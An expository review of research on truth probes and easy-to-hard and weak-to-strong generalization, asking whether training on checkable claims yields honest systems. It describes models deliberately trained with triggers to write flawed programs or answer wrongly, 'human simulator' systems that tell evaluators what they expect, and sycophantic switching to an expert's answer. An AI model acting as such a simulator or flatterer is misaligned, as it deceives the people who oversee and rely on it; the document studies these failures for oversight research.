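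Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. In earlier work, the method had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than guessing, even after they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Success on deliberately trained flaws therefore did not carry over to unintended ones, possibly because the model did not represent which programs were wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to find.

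### When the judges make no mistakes in training

Correct labels reward honesty on the questions they cover. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to call offside. If an infallible video review checks every decision and he is rewarded for the correct ones, his best policy is to report what he believes, even though the linesmen will sometimes mislead him. They prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

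Marking every training answer correctly does not rule out a simulator, which is a system whose goal is to match the evaluator. The proof of this theorem compares the simulator with a system whose goal is to say what is true. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals. The theorem assumes that the evaluator gets at least one case outside training wrong, and in that case the simulator gives the wrong answer too. A training strategy that might produce any system with a perfect training record could therefore produce the simulator.

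The theorem doesn't specify how likely this is, and a one-in-a-million chance would satisfy it. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So the result is partly about what developers can rule out. It is largely fair to object that the conclusion is close to an assumption, but the proof adds that the simulator is always among the candidates, however many correctly labelled examples the developers collect, as long as the evaluator would still go wrong somewhere else.

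Real training procedures start from a particular model and reach some solutions more easily than others, so they may favour honest systems over dishonest ones, or the reverse. If they reach honest solutions more easily, training on behaviour might produce honest systems every time, even if no one can prove that it will. Experiments, including those on easy-to-hard generalization, are needed to find out how often it does. The theorem also covers only strategies that judge systems by their behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what happens if developers use a model's internals to give feedback.

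### Do probes escape by reading activations?

The same argument applies to a supervised truth probe, even though it reads activations instead of answers. The reporter in the vault example also reads the predictor's internal calculations, but developers still choose it by how well it matches labels on checkable cases, and they choose the probe in the same way.

A linear probe has one advantage over that reporter. It only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't work out for itself what a person would conclude from a video. It can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents what people would conclude. But that seems quite likely for language models, because they learn to predict text written by people with all sorts of beliefs.

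Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why correct labels do little to ensure that a probe detects truth rather than a property that usually accompanies it. Researchers need statements that they can label with certainty, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements that qualify, truth is correlated with many other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, commonly believed, easy to verify online, in line with textbooks and socially acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do very well on such a dataset. If a few labels repeated popular errors, a probe for common belief could even score higher than a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found a questionable item in Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, the claim that humans have five senses,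 although people also sense balance and temperature.

Image classifiers have a similar problem. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise the ground. Researchers can fix this by adding pictures of cows on beaches. They can also separate truth from some of the properties that accompany it, for instance by adding true statements that few people believe. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that nobody can do this for every such property and still label the statements correctly. The clearest example on their list is "true and verifiable". To separate it from plain truth, a dataset would need true statements that nobody can verify, and so nobody could label them.

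They also found that probes failed on something much simpler. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters and applied them to negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on the other topics classified 81% to 83% of the ordinary scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, where guessing would get about half. They then trained new probes on all the ordinary statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

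These probes had learned something that correlated with truth in their training data but not in negated statements. The objection is therefore more than a logical possibility, at least for one model and one kind of probe in 2023. The result is weaker evidence about whether probes learn common belief. Negations of known facts are checkable, which is how Levinstein and Herrmann found the failure, and researchers can train on more of them. This kind of test would not detect a probe that departed from the truth only on uncheckable claims.

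Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying the wrong shares. Training a probe on truth labels likewise rewards accuracy, even if the probe achieves it by reversing something the model gets wrong. Truth labels test only the first of three conditions that they argue a pattern of activations must meet to count as the model's belief: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it in performing its tasks, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

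### Reasons to expect honesty anyway

One reply is that the honest solution is simpler. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to capture how the predictor represents a few human concepts. If training favours simple solutions, or if developers penalise complicated ones, training should produce the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues answer that this depends on the predictor. The complexity of simulating a person is fixed, but translation gets harder as the predictor's model of the world becomes less like ours. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor tracks solid objects, but takes a long calculation if it tracks only atoms or physical fields. If simulating a person takes a million parameters, a translator that needs 10,000 is simpler than the simulation, while one that needs 10 million is more complex.

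They are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But they object that the reasoning needed for the training questions may be too easy for this difference to matter. They leave open whether a carefully chosen set of questions could make translation faster than simulation.

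Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if a single conceivable predictor would defeat it, however unlikely that predictor is. Their counterexamples show that simplicity does not guarantee honesty, but give little indication of how often it would be enough. For linear probes, simplicity doesn't obviously help at all, because a direction for "true" and a direction for "commonly believed" are both lists of weights of the same length.

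A better reply for probes is that the model may have formed a representation of truth before anyone trained a probe on it. Despite their results, Levinstein and Herrmann support this part of the case for probes by rejecting the argument that a system which only predicts the next word cannot track truth. They argue that tracking truth may be a good way to predict text. If the model already has such a representation, the labels only need to pick out its direction, not define truth, and a few thousand easy statements might be enough for that.

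*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some encouraging evidence. It describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' middle layers usually still tracked the right answer, so they did not simply follow what the model was about to say. But the researchers had tied these errors to a keyword, and a probe that ignores such errors might still repeat a misconception that most people share. A model trained on human text likely represents common beliefs as well as facts, and easy statements can't show which of the two a probe tracks.

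## Do language models trained on easy questions answer hard ones well?

No one has proved how often training on checkable claims produces an honest system, but experiments can partly answer the question. Researchers train a model on easy questions, then score it on hard questions whose answers they know but left out of the training. How well the model does on the hard questions is called easy-to-hard generalization.

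In these experiments the training labels are correct but cover only easy questions. In the related problem of weak-to-strong generalization, the labels also cover hard questions but contain errors, because whoever produced them knows less than the model. The model could then score better in training by learning to reproduce those errors, just as a pupil could get better marks by learning a teacher's mistakes.

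### From school science to college physics

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples were often almost as useful as hard ones. They tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions:

- ARC, science questions from US schools, grades 3 to 8
- high-school and college questions in mathematics, computing and the natural sciences from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark
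- StrategyQA, yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words

Six of the difficulty measures reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from recall to evaluation), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh reflects how badly smaller models do on the question. The measures correlate only weakly with each other, so a question can be hard by one and easy by another.

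In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes and fine-tuned models on 160 examples. For each method they compared three scores on the hard questions: the model's accuracy with no examples, with easy examples and with hard examples. The supervision gap recovered is

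(easy − none) / (hard − none).

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones. The easy examples then recover (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 80% of the gap.

The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column shows how much examples helped compared with using none, when both the examples and the test questions covered every difficulty.

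| Question set | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) | Accuracy without and with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 | 85.9% → 91.8% |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 | 48.3% → 56.8% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 | 4.8% → 56.2% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 | 62.4% → 72.9% |

Two other difficulty measures for ARC gave 98% and 100%, so all the main estimates lie between 70% and 100%. But most of the intervals are wide, and the one for StrategyQA includes zero. They are wide partly because the formula divides by the benefit of hard examples, which is often small. If hard examples add only 8 points, an error of 4 points in the benefit of easy examples changes the result by 50 percentage points.

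Easy examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On the college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Model size made little difference. On MMLU, models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered close to 100% of the gap with high-school examples.

Ten questions written for eight-year-olds can't teach a model college physics, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring it out, perhaps by directing the model to a representation of truth like the one Marks and Tegmark describe. The examples might instead only show the model what format to answer in. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy on the hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were,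 so format is not the whole explanation. They did not run this test on GSM8K, where eight worked solutions raised accuracy from 5% to 56% and format could explain much more of the improvement.

The study also found that training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones are mislabeled more often. Hase and colleagues added errors to the labels used to train linear probes, always at twice the rate for hard questions. Once 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones were mislabeled, the probes trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than those trained on hard questions. Such error rates are realistic, since experts score about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on one set of difficult graduate-level questions. Developers who don't trust their labels for hard questions may therefore lose little by leaving those questions out.

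### Writing solutions and judging them

Judging a solution is often easier than writing one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the ability to judge solutions also carries over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. They gave their models solutions to learn from at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5.

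The researchers trained generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score them. Some evaluators were process reward models, which judge each step of a solution separately. Generators trained only on easy problems did slightly worse than those trained on all levels. With the better of two training sets, a 34-billion-parameter generator solved 32.2% of the 500 test problems after training on easy problems alone and 35.4% after training on all levels.

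To test the evaluators, Sun and colleagues had a generator write many solutions to each problem, then chose the final answer by a vote that weighted each solution by its evaluator score. The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and by a larger margin on hard problems, even though the evaluators had been trained only on easy ones. They concluded that evaluators generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than generators do.

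They then trained a generator by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's scores as part of the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones. The reported percentages imply about 260 hard problems, so the model solved about seven more of them. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning with correct final answers for all levels, but without the evaluator, it reached only 10.7% on the hard problems. This suggests that having correct answers to hard problems doesn't always help, though chance could explain differences of a few problems.

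The approach also worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems and 3% of competition problems, compared with 6% and 1% when the model wrote a single program.

These results are encouraging for truth probes, which also score claims instead of writing them. But mathematics suits an evaluator unusually well, because a step such as dividing both sides by 12 follows the same rule at level 1 and level 5. A claim that a plan has no harmful side effects doesn't break down into such familiar steps.

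### When the labels contain errors

Human labels on hard questions will often be wrong, so the weak-to-strong problem matters too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, used a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

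(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated this procedure with GPT-2 as the small model and Alibaba's Qwen-14B as the large one. On a set of science questions, GPT-2 reached 64.7% accuracy. Qwen-14B reached 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% when trained on correct ones. Training on GPT-2's labels therefore recovered (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7), or about 46%, of the gap between GPT-2 and the correctly trained Qwen-14B.

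The OpenAI measure uses the small model as its baseline, whereas Hase and colleagues use the large model before training. They prefer their baseline because a large model with no training often beats a small trained one. In that case, the OpenAI measure can count things the large model could already do as gains from the weak labels.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half the gap between the small model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels, across 22 language tasks. They raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Of the three kinds of task they tried, this one is closest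 to how developers train chatbots, so its result may matter more than the one on language tasks.

The 80% also makes the confidence method look more reliable than it is. Lang and colleagues found that Qwen-14B trained with this method scored 62.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, while the GPT-2 model that supplied the labels scored 64.9%. The method did help when a better small model supplied the labels.

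The large models partly became simulators of the small ones. Burns and colleagues found that the large models agreed with the small ones more often than the small ones were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger models copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. However, Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human mistakes. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned how a much smaller model makes mistakes, but future models will probably have detailed representations of how people make them. Learning to simulate a human may therefore be easier than learning to simulate GPT-2.

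### Harder questions and tempting wrong answers

A model can generalize well to harder questions without learning to judge truth. Researchers showed this in 2023 with reward models built on LLaMA, which they trained to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. In one training pair, one response named Titan as Saturn's largest moon and the other named Europa. They then tested the models on 69 shifts between training and test material, including from arithmetic to university mathematics and from English to Spanish.

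They compared how many examples a model judged correctly with how many it could judge correctly if trained directly on the new material. A model that judged 68 examples correctly without that training and 80 with it would score 85%. This was also the average score across the large changes in difficulty, language and skill.

Other tests included a temptation, such as a common misconception or a chance to flatter the user. On these, average accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing. Even the reward models that had done well on harder material did badly. Their judgments depended more on how likely a response was to appear in ordinary internet text than on whether it followed the instruction. Results were similar on tests of whether a response was truthful.

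The answer that sounds most like an authoritative text is usually correct for a university mathematics question but often wrong for a question about a popular myth. A test that changes only the difficulty can't distinguish a model that has learned to recognise truth from one that has learned to recognise plausible text. Either kind of model could have produced the 85% figure.

A classifier that predicts whether a model knows an answer can also work well on one new dataset and fail on another. Lang and colleagues trained one on ARC science questions alone to predict whether Qwen-14B would answer correctly. On another set of science questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.893, close to the 0.921 of a classifier trained on that set. On GSM8K mathematics, it reached 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.693 for a classifier trained on GSM8K. GSM8K differs from ARC in both subject and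 difficulty, so either difference could have caused the failure.

### Where transfer stopped

Burns and colleagues also ran an easy-to-hard experiment with correct labels, using chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has a rating that rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The researchers fine-tuned models on easy puzzles, with a maximum rating that ranged from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

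The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. The gains extended only a few hundred rating points above the training puzzles.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They defined difficulty by what models get wrong, ignoring human opinions. From a public leaderboard they collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six question sets, which covered science, mathematics, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. They then applied item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare questions and students. In the version they chose, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

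P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. The method finds the values that best fit all the answers together. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 12% chance on one with a difficulty of 3.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set from easiest to hardest and cut it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each model on the other nine bins and measured how much fine-tuning had changed its score.

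Gains were mostly small and clustered in bins close to the training bin. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter model improved on neighbouring bins but did much less well from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. Training on the hardest questions in one reasoning set also made models worse at the easy ones. On ARC, almost no training bin helped with any other, while on GSM8K the Qwen models improved moderately and the Llama models mostly did not.

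### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who finds the hard questions hard | Measure | Result on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Share of the benefit of hard examples | 72–100% with moderately easier examples |
| Sun and colleagues, reinforcement learning | People | Accuracy before and after | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | People | Accuracy before and after | No gain |
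| Kordi and colleagues | Models | Accuracy before and after | Little gain, sometimes a loss |

Most of the disagreement between Hase and Kordi comes from whether difficulty is measured for people or for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking of how hard questions are for models with school grade, reasoning steps and similar measures, and most of the correlations were close to zero. For example, a third-grade question about a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest of the ten bins, and two models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest bin. There are exceptions, such as GSM8K, where problems with more reasoning steps tend to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49).

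A set of questions that people find easy will therefore usually contain some that models find hard. A model trained on third- to fifth-grade science has already seen questions across much of the range of difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues removed this variety by training on a narrow band of difficulty, so it's unsurprising that their models generalized less well. Their ten bins also let them compare the easiest questions with the hardest, whereas two or three broad groups hide much of that gap. Hase and colleagues also found a decline when they tested a wider gap, from third grade to college.

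The studies' results also look further apart because they use different measures. Suppose a model scores 90% before training, 91% after easy training and 91% after hard training. Easy training recovered 100% of the gap between no training and hard training, which is Hase's measure, but it gained only one point, which is Kordi's. ARC, which both studies used, seems to be a case of this kind, since easy training recovered nearly the whole gap in Hase's study and gained almost nothing in Kordi's. Sun and colleagues decided against using a share of the gap because their models trained on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on all levels, which makes full training a poor upper limit.

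The models also differed in their earlier training. Hase's main results come from a model trained only to predict text, so a few examples could bring out a lot of ability it already had. Kordi's models had already been trained to follow instructions and answer questions, so fine-tuning could improve them less and harm them more. Kordi and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model worse, so they replaced these with correct solutions that the models had written themselves. Some of the losses on other question sets may likewise come from the fine-tuning itself. But that would not explain why gains were largest near the training bin, so difficulty probably matters as well.

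### Which difficulty matters for human oversight

For human oversight, the relevant measure of difficulty is how hard a question is for people, because people can only label answers they can check. Any adult can label the question about the rolling ball, so developers can add it to the training data however hard models find it. People most need honest answers to questions that models find easy but no available expert can answer, and Kordi's ranking would put those questions among the easy ones.

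This makes Hase's results more relevant than Kordi's, but his measures of difficulty only roughly track what people can check. A long question may be easy to label, and a grade level reflects what schools expect of children, not what a paid labeller can verify in ten minutes. A better measure would record how often the people who will do the labelling get each question right with the time and tools they have. The chess ratings come closest to this because they are based on people's attempts, and in that experiment training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones. Chess may be a special case, since hard puzzles require calculation that a model may be unable to do, and elicitation cannot supply a missing ability. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that transfer works whenever difficulty is measured by how people perform.

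The share of the gap recovered shows how much accuracy an overseer loses by lacking hard labels, while the absolute score shows whether the answers are good enough to use. On MMLU, easy examples recovered 97% of the gap, so an overseer would have lost almost no accuracy by having no college-level labels. But even with examples of all difficulties, the model got only 57% of the questions right.

### Hard questions with known answers

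The questions in these experiments ranged widely in difficulty, from third grade to college level, but even the hard ones had answers that somebody already knew and that people can check. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems.

The experiments give evidence against a crude human simulator, since a model that had learned to answer like a third-grader would have failed the college test. But they can't rule out a simulator that answers like well-informed people. Tests of truth probes on harder statements have the same limitation.

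Correct answers to the hard questions may also be unusually easy to elicit because people already know them. People have written explanations of college physics, and models have trained on many of them. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions, with their answers, were in the models' training data. Burns and colleagues raise the broader concern that their models learned from text in which people already performed the tasks. If a future model worked out something that no person has written down, that knowledge might be harder to elicit with a few easy examples.

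The models in these experiments are also old by late-2026 standards, and the largest model Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned was small even when they published. Many of the college questions are no longer hard for stronger models.

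## Do truth probes trained on simple statements work on harder questions?

Most experiments on easy-to-hard generalization measure a model's answers. But people want truth probes for cases where those answers are wrong, so a fair test needs hard questions that the model answers incorrectly even though it represents the correct answer internally. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built such a test by training models to give wrong answers when given a specific cue.

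### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* assembled 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight small open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. Bob's mistakes follow rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he approves of 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he places Sydney there. He accepts anyone with the right first name as the author of a book.

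The researchers then ranked the questions in each set by difficulty. Arithmetic counted as harder when the smaller number was larger, and questions about cities when the city had fewer inhabitants. For three sets of reading questions, they used the average error of a family of small models. They trained probes only on Alice's easiest quarter and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. To score a probe they computed

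(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where all three terms are AUROC values for telling right answers from wrong ones. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. Averaged over models and question sets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which is 75% of the way up. It used logistic regression on pairs of activations, which the researchers obtained by adding each of the two possible answers to the question in turn.

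Results varied widely by task. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and on the sentiment of product reviews, 81% on addition, 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On capital cities the figure was −103%, even though the probe scored only slightly below the floor. The models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes about capitals, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the probe scored about 0.85. A high percentage can also go with a low score. On modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but the ceiling was only 0.60, so its AUROC was about 0.57.

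A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's own contexts reached an AUROC of 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's contexts. The models therefore still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Nobody would have those labels in real use. Having labels only for Alice's easy questions lowered AUROC by about 0.07, though this is a rough estimate because the two probes read different activations.

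The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer instead of the right one. The researchers used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on the kind of question it was trained on. Applying this rule requires only easy labels, but the researchers chose it partly because they had seen that middle layers transferred better, and they needed the answers to Bob's questions to find that out.

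### How close is this to the real problem?

The test broadly matches the situation a developer would face, with trusted labels for easy questions, a model whose answers might be false, and harder questions whose answers nobody could check.

But the questions were easy for people. Anyone can check a subtraction, and the researchers warn against using their models' scores to judge how hard a question is for people. They also planted the errors themselves and marked them with a name in the prompt, whereas errors that a model learns from careless human ratings are unmarked. And the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones in Alice's contexts, so it may have strengthened the representation that the probes were meant to detect.

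The larger difference is in how the models go wrong. These models worked out the right answer for Alice and switched to something else for Bob. A human simulator would not switch, and would go wrong only where people are mistaken. The researchers note that their main experiment does not cover this possibility. The 75% is good evidence about models that work out the right answer and give a different one on cue, but it is little evidence about a probe that has learned to track human opinion.

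Bob's questions are harder than Alice's, and they also come with a cue for the model to answer falsely. Other studies change the kind of fact, for instance from facts about cities to facts about novels. Researchers use "generalization" for all of these shifts, but a probe can handle one and fail at another, and a shortage of labels explains some of these failures better than others.

### Harder content

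In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as "The salmon is a fish" and "Thallium has the symbol Tl", then tested them on exam and trivia questions. For the exam questions, they took 50 from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and paired each question with the right answer and one wrong answer. For the trivia questions, which came from TriviaQA, they had Llama-3.1-8B produce 20 answers to each question and tested whether the probes could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

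The probes did better than guessing on both, especially when the prompt included a few solved examples. On MMLU, their accuracy barely changed when three of the five solved examples were wrong. The probes therefore seem to respond to the answer they are judging, not to the reliability of the text around it.

To see whether this would be useful, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the trivia answers, keeping those that it scored as more likely true than false. The filter raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1% while keeping 80.3% of the answers. Per 1,000 answers, these percentages work out as follows:

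| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 514 | 289 | 803 |
| Removed | 39 | 158 | 197 |
| Total | 553 | 447 | 1,000 |

The filter removed few right answers but let through almost two-thirds of the wrong ones. It may be useful in a trivia app, but it would be a poor safeguard where each false answer does damage.

The simple training statements don't seem to explain the probes' poor results on harder questions. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on 70% of the MMLU questions and tested them on the remaining 30%, and these generally did worse than the probes trained on simple statements. Labels for harder questions of the right type therefore did not help, at least with about 2,000 training questions and a layer chosen for its performance on statements. An 8-billion-parameter model also lacks the knowledge to answer many exam questions, and a probe can't find that missing knowledge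 whatever labels it is trained on.

Poulis and colleagues made statements harder by adding steps while keeping the same kind of facts, so missing knowledge would not explain a probe's worse performance. An easy statement is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder one is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The only facts needed for either are the cities' locations. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC close to 1 on those lists but only 0.57 on lists of five.

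A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the model did represent much of the answer, and the two-city probe used the wrong direction. Labels for the harder statements would recover 0.25 of the lost AUROC but still leave a gap of 0.18.

Probes perform worse once the model has to count. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in France without keeping a tally. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of three cities, the AUROC had already fallen most of the way to its level for lists of five. Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on equations with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

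A truth probe can detect only what the model has worked out by the point in the text where the probe reads the model's activations. For "Paris is in France", the model needs to recall one fact. For the five-city list, it has to recall five facts, compare each with Germany and keep count before the full stop. A model that wrote out its count step by step might represent the total clearly at the end, but Poulis and colleagues tested statements without written working. Their hard statements are also longer than their easy ones, which may account for some of the drop. They tested no model larger than about 9 billion parameters.

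People can easily look up these cities, and developers who wanted a probe for counting could generate thousands of labelled lists in an afternoon. The experiment is evidence that a probe trained on easy statements can fail on harder ones, which is a problem for anyone using it on kinds of statements they have no labels for. But the harder statements here are hard only for the model, and the label shortage concerns statements that are hard for people.

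The drop in performance from having only easy labels therefore ranged from zero on MMLU to 0.25 on counting, with the Alice-and-Bob test in between. Researchers could measure this drop only because they also had the hard labels.

### A different kind of truth

A probe trained on geography might detect something specific to geography. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of claim:

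- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action was wrong

They trained a separate probe on each kind, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical claims. Probes can even transfer from arithmetic to geography. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on equations with a single operation averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones.

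Negation was the best-known counterexample, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on many sentences with "not". Bao and colleagues suspected that such failures came more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level. The probes failed on all six topics with the smallest Llama 2 model, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version. This trend supports the view that more capable models represent the truth of plain and negated sentences more similarly, and that some of the early failures were due to weak models.

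This is the most encouraging of the results for truth probes. The transfer mostly succeeds, so there is little failure for a shortage of labels to explain, but the source of the labels limits what we can conclude from this success. Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write most of the statements. For the empirical ones, their prompt asked for basic, widely known facts that were easy to verify. Claims about Peter Pan and claims about chromosomes are true in quite different ways, but people agree about both. A probe that detected what people generally accept would therefore transfer between these sets about as well as a probe that detected truth.

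Bao and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own probes and leave open how such probes would perform on systems that know more than people do.

### A different reason for saying something false

The probes that transferred well between kinds of truth did badly when Ying and colleagues changed the model's reason for giving an answer. One test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction from an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who gave an answer. In 8.5% of cases Llama switched from its original answer to the expert's, and the researchers counted these cases as lies. For comparison, they used the same question and expert but had the expert agree with Llama's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of claim scored about 0.55 on this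 test.

The model may have changed its mind. If a Stanford professor contradicts you about physics, you may sincerely defer, and a probe that detects no lie would be right. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had originally been more than 50% confident, and they got similar results when they kept only cases where it had originally been correct. The problem remains, though, because someone who is 60% sure can still reasonably defer to a professor.

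Their other test is harder to interpret. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods. But "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is not a lie if a lie has to be something the model believes is false. On these labels, a probe that tracked truth regardless of the instruction would score close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would score close to 1. The actual score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither cleanly, which is worse than tracking either one consistently.

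Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together, and it performed about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set. So one direction can handle all these cases. Training on facts alone doesn't find it because many directions separate true facts from false ones, and the factual labels can't distinguish the one that also works for sycophancy from the rest.

They could also predict almost exactly which probes would transfer to which sets. If a and b are the weights of two probes, the usual way to compare their directions treats every activation as equally important. Ying and colleagues instead computed

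similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Activations that hardly vary then count for little. Suppose there are only two activations, with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation between them. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0. The formula gives (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.98, because the probes disagree only about an activation that barely changes. Across pairs of sets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

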